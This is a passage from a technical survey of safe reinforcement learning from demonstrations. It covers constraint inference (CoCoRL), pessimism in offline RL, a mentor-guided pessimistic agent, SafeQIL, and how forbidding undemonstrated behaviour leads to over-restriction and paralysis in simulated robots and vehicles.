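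Each flat side of the hull is equivalent to one cost limit. The learner can therefore use these limits, along with the reward for a new task, in any standard method for constrained reinforcement learning. It may infer more or fewer limits than really exist.

### What lies outside the hull

A driver who speeds 15% of the time and tailgates 15% of the time is safe if the true rule allows up to 20% of each, but breaks the rule if it caps the two combined at 20%. Ana and Ben comply with both rules, so we can't tell from their recordings which one is true.

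Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and costs makes every demonstrator's behaviour optimal and the new policy unsafe. They suppose that only policies in the hull are safe, and give each demonstrator a reward that is the same everywhere. Every policy is then equally good, so each demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. Therefore, no method can guarantee that a larger set is safe without further assumptions.

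The result allows for every possible hidden rule, including absurd ones. A driver who never speeds or tailgates also lies outside Ana and Ben's hull, but would be unsafe only if the hidden rule required a minimum amount of bad driving. Anyone who knows from a source other than the recordings that less speeding and less tailgating are never worse can safely add this driver to the set, along with everyone else below the line.

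If the demonstrations are exactly optimal, they also show that some policies are certainly unsafe. To establish this, Lindner and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of the features and that each demonstrator's reward distinguishes between at least two of the demonstrated policies. Some policies outside the hull would then score higher than a demonstrator's chosen policy under any reward that could explain that choice, so the constraint must have ruled them out. This resembles the inference Zhang and colleagues draw from better routes, but it doesn't require knowing the reward. It divides policies into safe, unsafe and undecided, and CoCoRL forbids both the unsafe and the undecided ones.

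### How many demonstrations the hull needs

A safe hull may still be too small to be useful. To prove that it eventually contains what the learner needs, Lindner and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of the features and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks. They also assume at first that each demonstrator is optimal.

The true safe set then has flat sides and corners, and every task has a best policy at one of the corners. Leaving aside some degenerate cases, each demonstration reveals a corner. The learner loses reward only when a new task calls for a corner that no demonstrator has revealed. If the safe set has at most V corners, the chance of losing any reward is no more than δ once the number of demonstrations k satisfies

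k ≥ log(δ/V) / log(1 − δ/V)

For ten corners and a 10% chance of loss, the formula gives 459 demonstrations. For 100 corners, it gives about 6,900. The formula has to cover the worst case, in which some corners come up very rarely. If ten corners were all equally likely, 22 demonstrations would be enough.

The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features. Lindner and colleagues roughly estimate that four constraints produce about 16 corners with four features and about 1,000 with ten. In simple simulations without dynamics, they found that more features required more demonstrations, while more constraints made no noticeable difference. They also prove that the expected loss shrinks to zero when demonstrators choose noisily, as in the model behind maximum likelihood.

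In practice, the learner has to estimate each policy's feature expectations from a few recordings, which weakens the safety guarantee. If Ben happened to tailgate for 40% of his recorded trip, the learner would take 40% to be acceptable. With enough recordings of each demonstrator, such errors become small with high probability. A stricter version of the method accepts only policies that would be in the hull for every plausible value of the estimates, but it may accept none when there are few recordings.

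### Gridworlds and a driving intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and 10 "limited" cells, which had a cap on how often the agent could visit them. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds. In one version the new tasks resembled the demonstrated ones, and in another the goals were in different places. In a third, the agent learned in a grid where its moves sometimes had unintended results, then acted in one where they never did.

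CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three versions, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulated. The main competing methods used inverse reinforcement learning, which explains behaviour by a reward instead of a limit, and none of them learned safe policies. A simple case shows why. If a rule allows each of two actions at most half the time, the only safe policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. The coin toss is optimal only if both actions earn the same reward, but then choosing the same action every time is also optimal, and that breaks the rule.

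The driving test used a simulated four-way intersection, where a car could turn left, turn right or go straight. The hidden limits capped speeding at 20% of steps, following too closely at 20%, leaving the road at 10% and collisions at 5%. "Safe" here means staying within these limits, which would be dangerously lax on a real road.

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the hull was small, the search for a policy inside it occasionally failed, and the car fell back on standing still before the intersection, which earned no reward. Every policy the search found in the hull was safe.

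The designers treated the fallback, standing still, as safe because of outside knowledge, not because anyone had demonstrated it. A parked car presumably never speeds or leaves the road, so if every demonstrator occasionally did one or the other, standing still would lie outside the hull.

### Does the method only replay old behaviour?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but object that it makes the learner replay combinations of what the experts did. They argue that such a learner cannot meaningfully generalise and may do extremely badly on a new task. Their own method can permit behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but it requires the reward for each task and a reasonable set of candidate constraints.

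The grid experiments partly support them. Lindner and colleagues included a baseline that stored the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each new task. When the goals moved, CoCoRL did exactly as well as this baseline. The features in these grids recorded how often the agent took each action in each cell, so the hull contained only mixtures of the demonstrated policies, and a mixture never earns more than the best policy in it. Reusing an old policy probably lost little reward here, because with 20 goals scattered over 100 cells, an old route will often pass through some of the new goals.

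When the moves became reliable, however, the stored policies broke the limits because the same choice of moves now led the agent into the limited cells at different rates. CoCoRL restricts those rates directly, so it could work out new moves that stayed within the limits. A similar difference appeared at the intersection when the other drivers became more aggressive.

The strongest evidence against the objection comes from a test in which all the demonstrators turned left or right and the new task was to go straight on. The stored policies could only turn, but CoCoRL drove straight across safely and with good rewards.

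It could do this because Lindner and colleagues chose to give the constraint learner only four of the simulator's nine features: speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. The other five include which way the car went, its speed and its heading. With only the four features, going straight can have the same feature expectations as a mixture of left and right turns, so it falls inside the hull. They say the method also works with all nine features but needs more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to learn that the other five are harmless. With all nine, every demonstration and every mixture of them would have scored zero for going straight, so the hull would have excluded the new task until somebody demonstrated it.

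## Pessimism toward unsupported actions in offline reinforcement learning

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings and never lets it try anything out during training. Researchers in this neighbouring field also keep agents close to recorded behaviour, though for a different reason. They originally worried that an agent would badly overestimate the value of actions it had no data on. The usual remedy, *pessimism*, lowers the estimated value of actions that the data support poorly. It resembles the demonstrated-only rule, but it penalises departures from the data instead of forbidding them.

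Each record in an offline dataset holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agents that produced the data need not be experts, and some datasets deliberately include reckless ones. Some datasets also record the safety cost of each step, which safe demonstrations alone never do.

### Why untried actions look too good

Most methods learn a *Q-value*, Q(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. They train a neural network until its estimates roughly satisfy

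Q(s, a) = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. The maximum covers every action a′ available there, including actions that nobody recorded, and for those the network can only extrapolate. Some of its estimates will be too high and others too low, and the maximum picks out the high ones.

Suppose ten untried actions are each truly worth 5, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 8.1, enough to beat a well-documented action worth 8. Training then copies the inflated figure into the value of the previous state, and from there into the one before. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent learning online would correct such an error by trying the action and observing the result, which an offline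 agent cannot do.

Pessimism counters this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. In its general form, the agent picks the action a that maximises

Q̂(s, a) − w u(s, a)

Here Q̂ is the estimated value, u measures how uncertain the estimate is, and w is a weight the designer chooses. Suppose a supported action is worth 8 with negligible uncertainty, while an unseen action has an estimated value of 12 with an uncertainty of 3. The unseen action scores 12 − 3w, so the supported action scores higher when w exceeds 4/3. If the unseen action's estimate were 20, w would have to exceed 4.

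Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang gave the main theoretical argument for this subtraction in 2021. A simplified version with a single decision shows how it works. Suppose u is a reliable error bound, so every true value Q lies within u of its estimate. The agent sets w to 1 and picks the action a with the highest *lower confidence bound*, Q̂ − u. If a* is the best action, then

Q(a) ≥ Q̂(a) − u(a) ≥ Q̂(a*) − u(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2u(a*)

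The agent therefore loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best action, however little data there is on the other actions. Over many steps, the bound adds up the uncertainties that the best policy would encounter, so the data only have to cover one good policy.

In the example, if the error bound of 3 is reliable, the unseen action is worth at least 9, and an agent with w = 1 is right to take it, judged by reward alone. Larger weights make sense when the designer doubts the error bounds, as designers usually should with neural networks.

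### How designers have built the penalty

In a small grid, counts can be used to estimate uncertainty. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) uses Jin, Yang and Wang's algorithm with a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the data contain an action in a given state. The penalty after a hundred records is a tenth of the penalty after one.

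Counting fails when states are continuous, and two methods from 2020 handle this differently. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, learns several models of the environment from the data. It marks a state-action pair as unknown when the models' predictions disagree by more than a threshold. The agent then trains in a modified model where every unknown pair leads to a *halt state*, which it can never leave and which gives a low reward at every step. This penalizes uncertain outcomes rather than bad ones, so a crash that all the models predict counts as known, as it does in Castañeda and colleagues' model-agreement filter.

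Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, needs no separate measure of uncertainty. As Xu and colleagues describe it, CQL adds two terms to the training objective. One lowers the values of actions the learned policy would choose, and the other raises the values of actions in the data. The two terms roughly cancel when the policy chooses actions found in the data, but only the first applies when it chooses other actions, so the values of those actions are lowered.

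Neither method represents a safety constraint. Xu and colleagues studied datasets that mix safe and unsafe behaviour, where every step has a recorded cost and the policy's expected total cost must stay under a known limit. An obvious approach is to estimate future cost alongside future reward and keep the policy close to the data. They argue that staying close to the data can conflict with staying under the limit, because a policy that matches the data also matches its unsafe actions. Training only on the safe recordings removes the conflict, but it discards high-reward steps that a safe policy could have reused.

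Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) treats unsupported actions as unsafe. It trains a generative model on the recorded actions and uses it to flag policy actions that look unlike them. Training pushes the estimated future cost of flagged actions above the limit, to a target of 1.5 times the limit in the CPQ experiments. The reward estimate then assigns zero value to any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit, which is the lowest possible value because rewards in this setting are never negative.

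If CPQ flags the unseen action in the earlier example, the action's value falls from 12 to 0, and it would also fall to 0 from 20 or 2,000. This is nearly a ban, though it depends on CPQ flagging the action. As a side effect, the artificially high costs spread to recorded actions near the edge of the data, which can then look unsafe too.

More recent work has kept the penalties but changed the methods that use them. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to generate the agent's actions. A penalty based on learned reward and cost estimates steers it towards high reward with few violations. The method outperforms strong earlier methods across 38 tasks in DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline learning, and adapts to new cost limits without retraining. Hu and colleagues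 describe safety, reward and closeness to the data as three competing goals, so they don't expect closeness to the data to provide safety by itself.

### Safe behaviour from the wrong reward

Li and colleagues took standard offline datasets and replaced the rewards with zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained five offline methods on the altered datasets, and their experiments involved about 16,000 agents.

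One task is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. Another is the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. The table gives scores for ATAC, a pessimistic method, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
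| Hopper, mixture of policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first dataset, agents with the wrong reward, which favoured doing badly, scored higher than agents with the true one and about twice as high as the recorded behaviour. They also stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed, compared with an average of 808 for agents with the true reward and 457 in the recordings.

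The way the recordings end explains this result. A hopper recording stops when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues deleted the final step of each fall. Any action that leads to a fall therefore leads out of the data, where a pessimistic agent expects very low value. The agent can stay in the data indefinitely only by staying upright, and the robots that stayed upright longest in this dataset also travelled well.

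Suppose the reversed reward subtracts 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, so hopping forever is worth −100. An ordinary online agent would fall over at once to stop losing points. A pessimistic agent keeps hopping if it values leaving the data at −200, the floor that Li and colleagues' settings for ATAC would give here. If it valued leaving at −50, it would fall too.

They call this effect the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem, in which it maximises whatever reward it has subject to

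E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ 0

where c is 1 for state-action pairs outside the support of the data and 0 for those inside. This is the demonstrated-only rule, written as a cost limit with a budget of zero. The designers of these algorithms never wrote such a constraint into them. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data, the agent will with high probability visit only safe states, whatever its reward.

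Doing the task well also requires what Li and colleagues call *positive data bias*, which means that any policy that stays in the data and does well on the wrong reward does nearly as well on the true one. The other two datasets in the table lack much of this bias. The hopper mixture comes from many policies, so it contains several ways to stay upright, some of them slow. The half-cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, so a policy can stay in the data and still run badly.

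Goal-reaching tasks can have their own bias. In a set of 15 robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues marked success as a state that lasts forever, while failed attempts timed out. When the task was to insert a peg from the side, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with the reversed reward and 82% with the true one. Plain imitation of the data succeeded 58% of the time.

The effect also depends on the method. On recordings of a mediocre two-legged walker, ATAC scored at least 72.7 with every wrong reward, but CQL fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 14.5 or less with the wrong ones.

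Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can do harm when the reward is unreliable. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' advice to use demonstrations of many tasks. Varied data widen the set of behaviours open to the agent, so the reward has more influence over which one the agent picks, and this improves performance only if the reward is right.

The results also depend on what the data leave out. If the final steps of the falls had stayed in, lying on the ground would have counted as a supported state, and the agent could have "survived" by falling over. In a separate test on 16 safety tasks with the true reward, Li and colleagues first deleted every step with a recorded cost. ATAC then stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did so on seven. That is remarkable for a method not designed to account for cost. But on the four tasks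 that involve circling, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, even though its training data contained no steps with a cost. Li and colleagues suspect that these datasets are hard, since the specialised methods also struggled with most of them.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Deleting the dangerous steps requires someone who can recognise them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, aim to protect against disasters that nobody has described. Their agent is a mathematical ideal that learns online and assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world models. At every step it selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

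A mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, can act in the agent's place. The agent is more likely to hand over control when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward. It always hands over control when that estimate is zero for every policy.

The theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as a certain kind of accident. The probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause E is at least

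1 − (1 − β) / p

where p is the agent's initial belief in a particular imaginary world. That world behaves exactly like the real one until E happens, and then gives zero reward for ever.

The proof relies on the real world and its pessimistic double predicting the same observations until E happens, so the ratio of the agent's belief in the double to its belief in the real world stays fixed until then. The chance that its belief in the real world ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100. If β is close enough to 1, the double therefore stays among the worlds that the agent considers. Causing E is worth nothing in the double, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

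β may have to be very close to 1. If p is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that an initial period in which the mentor acts could make the starting beliefs much more favourable.

The guarantee assumes that the agent's models include the true world. They must also include the double, which requires a program that can recognise E within the computing limits that define that set of models. Real rewards must also stay above some positive minimum.

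Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor's policy is one of those the agent considers possible. They don't require the mentor to be safe, because the theorem covers only the agent's own actions. But once the mentor has caused E, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again. We therefore have to trust the mentor to avoid disasters, although the mentor doesn't need to be able to describe them.

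In the long run this agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time, so it doesn't merely copy the mentor. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will very probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can check this within the same limits. This is less strict than the demonstrated-only rule, which forbids whatever the demonstrator happened not to do.

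The theorem does not distinguish harmful from harmless novelty, so the first crossing of a new, sound bridge also counts as an unprecedented event. The agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as a guide for practical approximations.

### Capping values away from the demonstrations

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, by George Papadopoulos and George Vouros, presents SafeQIL, which applies pessimism to the inverse problem of learning from safe demonstrations that have no recorded costs. Unlike the offline methods, SafeQIL also trains in a simulator, so it visits states that the demonstrator never entered.

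SafeQIL's discriminator, like those described earlier, scores each state between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the demonstrations. If the discriminator is perfectly trained on equal numbers of examples from the demonstrations and the learner's own practice, a state that both visit equally often scores 0.5. A state that only the learner visits scores 0, whether it is a cliff or an empty car park. The score measures familiarity, which SafeQIL uses as a stand-in for safety.

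When the score is high, the learner trains mostly on the task reward. When the score is low, its logarithm replaces the task reward, giving a penalty of about 0.7 at a score of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. A cap also limits the state's estimated value.

The program sets the cap to the estimated value of the demonstrator's action in the most similar demonstrated state. If the learner's estimate exceeds the cap, training penalises the square of the excess, multiplied by 1 minus the score. With an estimate of 12, a cap of 8 and a score of 0.25, the penalty is 0.75 × 4², or 12. With an estimate of 6, there is no penalty.

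The cap applies to every action in an unfamiliar state, but the learner can still rank those actions. An action that leads back to familiar states lets the agent earn task rewards again, so the agent can learn to recover after a mistake. Papadopoulos and Vouros would ideally keep the value of every unsupported action below that of every demonstrated one, but they can prove this only if the safety test returns yes or no. If it returns a score in between, an unsupported action with a high enough reward may still be valued above a demonstrated one.

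They tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots and hazards. A person used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations of each task, all without violations. The rival methods included ICRL, which learns a constraint with a neural network, and VICRL, a version that learns a probability distribution over constraints. The table gives each learner's average reward, then its average cost, over three training runs.

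| Task | Human | No constraint | SafeQIL | ICRL, setting 1 | ICRL, setting 2 | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 23.2 / 63 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 28.4 / 178 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | 0.3 / 222 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 |
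| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | 0.0 / 203 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than ICRL on all four tasks. VICRL's average cost was lower than SafeQIL's on three of the four, which contradicts the claim in the paper's conclusion that SafeQIL had lower costs than both methods. VICRL was clearly better on the circling task, with almost the same reward and less than a fifth of the cost, but its rewards on the two car tasks were far worse than SafeQIL's. The results also varied a lot between runs; SafeQIL's cost on the button task, for instance, averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 73.

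SafeQIL gave up a lot of reward for safety. On the goal task, it earned 81% less reward than the unconstrained learner and reduced cost by 30%. The tradeoff was much better on the circling task, where it earned 54% less reward and reduced cost by 93%. Its rewards on both car tasks were negative, so it hardly did them.

Perhaps no safe agent can earn as much reward as the unconstrained learner, so the human is a fairer standard. On three tasks the human earned more than SafeQIL and never broke the constraint. A learner that reproduced the demonstrations would have done better on both reward and safety. SafeQIL was therefore too cautious to do these tasks well, yet it still broke the constraint.

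Papadopoulos and Vouros also removed parts of the method one at a time on the goal task. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34 to 45 and the reward fell to 1.1. Removing the cap lowered the average cost to 29, but the standard deviation across runs grew from 3 to 14. On this evidence, the cap makes training more consistent, and the penalty does more to keep the agent safe.

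More demonstrations did not reliably help either. When the number of demonstrations rose from 40 to 320, SafeQIL's cost rose from 34 to 44 on the goal task and from 57 to 77 on the pushing task. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's driving style drifted between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. If so, SafeQIL's caps would also conflict, because each cap comes from a single similar state.

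### Uncertain value is not a prohibition

Pessimism and the demonstrated-only rule lead to similar behaviour when every recording is safe. They differ when the data include harmful actions, because uncertainty about an action's value falls as evidence accumulates, whether or not the action is allowed. Suppose a delivery firm's records include thousands of vans running red lights. Running the light is worth 10 because it saves time, waiting is worth 8, and the uncertainty about each is 0.1. Both actions receive the same penalty, so the van runs the light however heavily uncertainty is weighted. More records of vans running lights would only reduce the penalty for doing so.

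The methods that guard against this use information beyond the reward and the support of the data. CPQ uses a recorded cost for every step, and Li and colleagues used such costs to delete the dangerous steps. Demonstrations assumed to be safe provide the same protection, but only to the extent that the demonstrator really was safe.

A penalty can also fail to rule out the action that the demonstrations warn against most strongly. The commuter in the earlier example always takes route B, worth −2, although A is worth −1, C is worth −3 and D is worth −6. Suppose a pessimistic learner subtracts the same penalty from A, C and D because none of them appears in the recordings. C and D are already worse than B, so on this commute the penalty matters only for A. If it is less than 1, the learner still takes A.

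Yet the commuter's refusal to take a faster road is the best evidence in the recordings that something is wrong with it. The penalty doesn't reflect this evidence, because it depends on whether A appears in the data, not on why it is missing. The more time an avoided route would save, the more strongly its absence suggests a problem, but the more easily its reward outweighs the penalty. If A saved 40 minutes instead of 10, a penalty of 3 would no longer keep the learner off a closed bridge.

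The deterrent is even weaker when the bad outcome is uncertain, because value estimates are averages. An action with a 1% chance of ending in a state worth −200 loses only 2 points for the risk, so a reward of 3 makes it worthwhile. A hard constraint would rule out the action regardless of the reward.

A designer can set the penalty for unsupported actions so high that no reward in the task outweighs it. Pessimism then becomes the demonstrated-only rule in practice, and the learner avoids the open route C as well as the closed routes.

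## How forbidding the undemonstrated leads to over-restriction and paralysis

Avoiding route C doesn't slow the commuter on an ordinary morning, because B is faster anyway. The mistake starts to matter when B floods or the office moves. *Over-restriction* means forbidding states or actions that are safe. It becomes *paralysis* when the agent has no permitted way to do its task, or no permitted action at all. The demonstrated-only rule can cause both in four ways, which often make each other worse.

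### Safe states that nobody happened to visit

The simplest cause of over-restriction is a short record. Suppose a town has 1,000 safe streets, and each recorded trip has a 1% chance of using any given one. After 100 trips, about 366 streets are still missing from the record, and after 300 trips, about 49. Routes are affected much more than single streets, because one missing street blocks the whole route. If streets entered the record independently, a new route of ten streets would have a 1% chance of being fully permitted after 100 trips and a 60% chance after 300. Real trips overlap, so popular routes are more likely to be permitted than these figures indicate, and obscure ones less likely.

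*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* shows this error on a six-by-six grid. Its method, MOCI, received 20 simulated trips from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Ten came from an agent that prefers grass and ten from one that prefers rocks, mixed together without labels. Neither agent could enter water. MOCI grouped the trips by preference, then kept banning unvisited tiles as long as each ban improved the fit by more than a threshold. It correctly forbade the water tiles, but it also forbade several safe tiles, including a plain one towards the top right, because neither agent had visited them.

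Over 50 simulated datasets, MOCI found about 96% of the forbidden tiles, but about 13% of its bans were false. It wrongly forbade only 2% of the safe tiles. That rate would be higher under the demonstrated-only rule, which has no threshold and would forbid every safe tile that the trips missed. False bans were most common with a single demonstration and became rarer with more. They rose slightly when the grid grew from 25 tiles to 100 while the number of trips stayed at 20. MOCI's mistakes tend to fall on tiles that another route would be likely to cross, because banning a tempting tile improves the fit most.

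With continuous states, the cut-off for similarity determines how much of the safe region the learner forbids. Seo and colleagues trained one version of their filter on 1,000 safe trajectories of a simulated car, with no examples of the forbidden area. At their calibrated cut-off, the filter rejected 7% of the safe states and accepted 5% of the unsafe ones. A stricter cut-off more than doubled the share of safe states rejected, to 15%, but only reduced the share of unsafe states accepted to 4%.

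### Tasks that need new states

More recordings of the same task don't help when a new task leads somewhere else. The commuter could record a thousand more trips to the office without taking the road to the farm, and the learner would still forbid the first delivery there. For the same reason, CoCoRL with all nine features would have ruled out driving straight on.

Zhang and colleagues tested plain imitation in simulated mazes using IQ-Learn, which copies the expert's behaviour without learning an explicit constraint. They ran it from 20 safe starting positions. In one maze it spent 0.1% of its time in forbidden areas but reached the goal from only 5 of the 20 starts. A planner using the constraint their own method had learned reached the goal from about 18 starts and spent 8.5% of its time in forbidden areas. A planner that knew the true constraint reached the goal from 19 starts, but still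 spent 3.2% of its time in forbidden areas because its steering sometimes clipped corners.

Imitation appeared safe in that maze but got little done. In another maze, IQ-Learn reached the goal from only half the starts and spent 12.4% of its time in forbidden areas. Copying safe behaviour can therefore reduce task performance without making the agent safe.

### How bans spread backwards

Banning one state can make others unusable. Scobee and Sastry treat any state with no permitted action as forbidden, then forbid every action certain to lead into such a state. This may leave an earlier state with no permitted action, so they repeat the process until nothing changes.

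An agent that repeats a recorded trip from start to finish avoids this problem, because every recorded move leads to a state where the demonstrator made another recorded move, until the trip ends. The problem arises when the task changes. Suppose the recorded delivery trips all end at a warehouse, which vans reach by a one-way lane through points A, B and C. A new task continues past the warehouse to a shop next door. No recording shows a van leaving the warehouse, so the warehouse has no permitted exit and the learner forbids the move from C into it. C then has no permitted action, so the learner forbids the move from B to C, and then the move from A to B. The missing move has closed the whole lane, even though every demonstrator used it safely. The prohibitions stop spreading backward only at a junction with another recorded exit.

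It also stops wherever the agent is allowed to wait. MOCI's grid includes an action for staying put. If a learner forbids states but not actions, an agent in a permitted state can always stay there, so it always has a permitted action. The agent may still have no route to its goal, in which case it can wait forever.

Random outcomes make the spread far worse. Suppose an agent moves on a nine-by-nine grid where any move may slip in any of the four directions, and the learner forbids every action with any chance of entering a forbidden state. If the centre cell is forbidden, the four cells beside it have no safe action, so they become forbidden too. Their neighbours become forbidden in the next round. After eight rounds the whole grid is forbidden, even if the original ban was correct. A usable rule has to allow some small probability of entering a forbidden state, as McPherson and colleagues'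 risk limits do.

Scobee and Sastry handle chance differently. They assume that nobody selects a recording as a demonstration if it ended in a dead end, so they delete those outcomes and rescale the probabilities of the rest. They caution that the rescaled probabilities describe the selected recordings, not how the system behaves. An agent that planned with these probabilities would treat a move with a 10% chance of a dead end as having no risk of one.

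Momentum extends bans in the same way, and how far it extends them depends on the demonstrator's vehicle, as Qadri and colleagues point out. A lorry that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. If the learner treats an unrecorded stretch of road as a wall, it must also forbid that speed on the 50 metres before it. A car that brakes twice as hard needs only 25 metres, so a constraint learned from the lorry would forbid the car from driving at 20 m/s on 25 metres of road where it could do so safely. For a vehicle with worse brakes than the lorry's, the learned ban would be too short.

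Seo and colleagues designed their filter to spread caution backwards to earlier states. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table gives the results over 1,000 random starts.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
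| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and anything uncertain | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last filter does not distinguish unfamiliar situations from ordinary randomness, such as a block that sometimes wobbles. It prevented failure in only 2 more runs per 100 than the filter above it, but left 20 more unfinished.

### Slipping out with no way back

An agent can also leave the support, the region that the recordings cover, by accident. If it has a 1% chance of leaving at each step, its chance of staying inside for 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A robot that chooses ten actions a second takes 200 steps in 20 seconds. To have a 90% chance of staying inside that long, its risk per step would have to be about 0.05%.

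Slipping out matters much less if the agent can get back in. At each step, let p be the chance that an agent inside slips out and q the chance that an agent outside returns. In the long run, the share of time the agent spends inside is q / (p + q). With p at 1%, this share is 98% if q is 50% and 83% if q is 5%. If q is zero, the agent never returns after its first slip.

The demonstrated-only rule pushes q towards zero, because careful demonstrators rarely get into trouble and so rarely show how to get out of it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *RaC* that only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, contain any recovery. Their remedy is to have a person take over when the robot seems about to fail, steer it back to a familiar position and then finish the step. They argue that returning is usually easier to learn than finishing, because many more positions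 count as a successful return than as a successful finish.

More error-free demonstrations do not teach a robot to recover when something goes wrong. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 50 successful demonstrations for tabletop tasks such as stacking cubes. The robots succeeded 37.5% of the time from a normal start, averaged over four tasks, but never when something had already gone wrong at the start. Adding 300 recordings of people doing the tasks successfully raised the success rate from a normal start to 45%, but the robots still never recovered from a bad start.

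Small disturbances can have a similar effect. In *ExpertGen* (2026), random pushes to the hand during the task cut a base policy's success at lifting a banana from about 80% to 1.9%, and at opening a drawer from 87% to 58%. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry to a simulated housework contest, notes that a single failed grasp ends many attempts and that the demonstrations contain almost no recoveries. Adding recovery examples raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to 60–75%. The examples probably helped most while the policy was undertrained, since further training of the main policy closed most of the gap.

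Rewarding an agent for resembling the demonstrations does not confine it to demonstrated behavior either. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* includes a learner called SAC-GAIL, which is rewarded only for this resemblance. It earned 63% of the human's reward on the goal task, 49% on circling, 10% on pushing and 1% on the button task. Its average costs ranged from 34 to 98, while the human's were zero.

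All these robots were free to act outside the recordings, and they mostly acted badly. An agent under a strict ban is worse off, because the ban also forbids the actions that would return it to situations in the recordings.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

An agent with no permitted action still has to do something, and even stopping has consequences because the world around it keeps moving. Designers often overlook this and assume that the agent can safely stop. CoCoRL's fallback of standing still before a junction is reasonable because cars often wait there, but a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway endangers its passengers and everyone behind it.

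"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for a machine in motion. A car keeps rolling when the driver stops touching the controls, and a drone falls if it switches off its motors. Stopping takes a sequence of actions, and every state along the way has to be safe, including the last.

Some systems cannot wait. Seo and colleagues' simulated car always travels at 1 m/s and can only steer. Its tightest circle is 1.6 metres across, and in one experiment the safe strip was 1.2 metres wide, so the car could not wait by driving in circles and had to keep moving along the strip.

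Harm can also occur while the agent does nothing. If a kitchen robot puts a pan of oil on a hot stove and then freezes in an unfamiliar position, the oil keeps heating. In the block experiment, Seo and colleagues counted unfinished runs separately from failures. That makes sense when the only hazard is a falling block, but for the kitchen robot, stopping partway could itself be a failure.

The recordings seldom show which kind of situation the agent is in. Motorway drivers hardly ever stop in a traffic lane, so the demonstrated-only rule forbids stopping there. If the agent has also drifted into an unrecorded state, the rule forbids continuing as well. The designer then has to use outside knowledge to choose a fallback, and the right choice depends on the state. On a motorway, the right fallback might be to keep pace with the traffic until the next exit.

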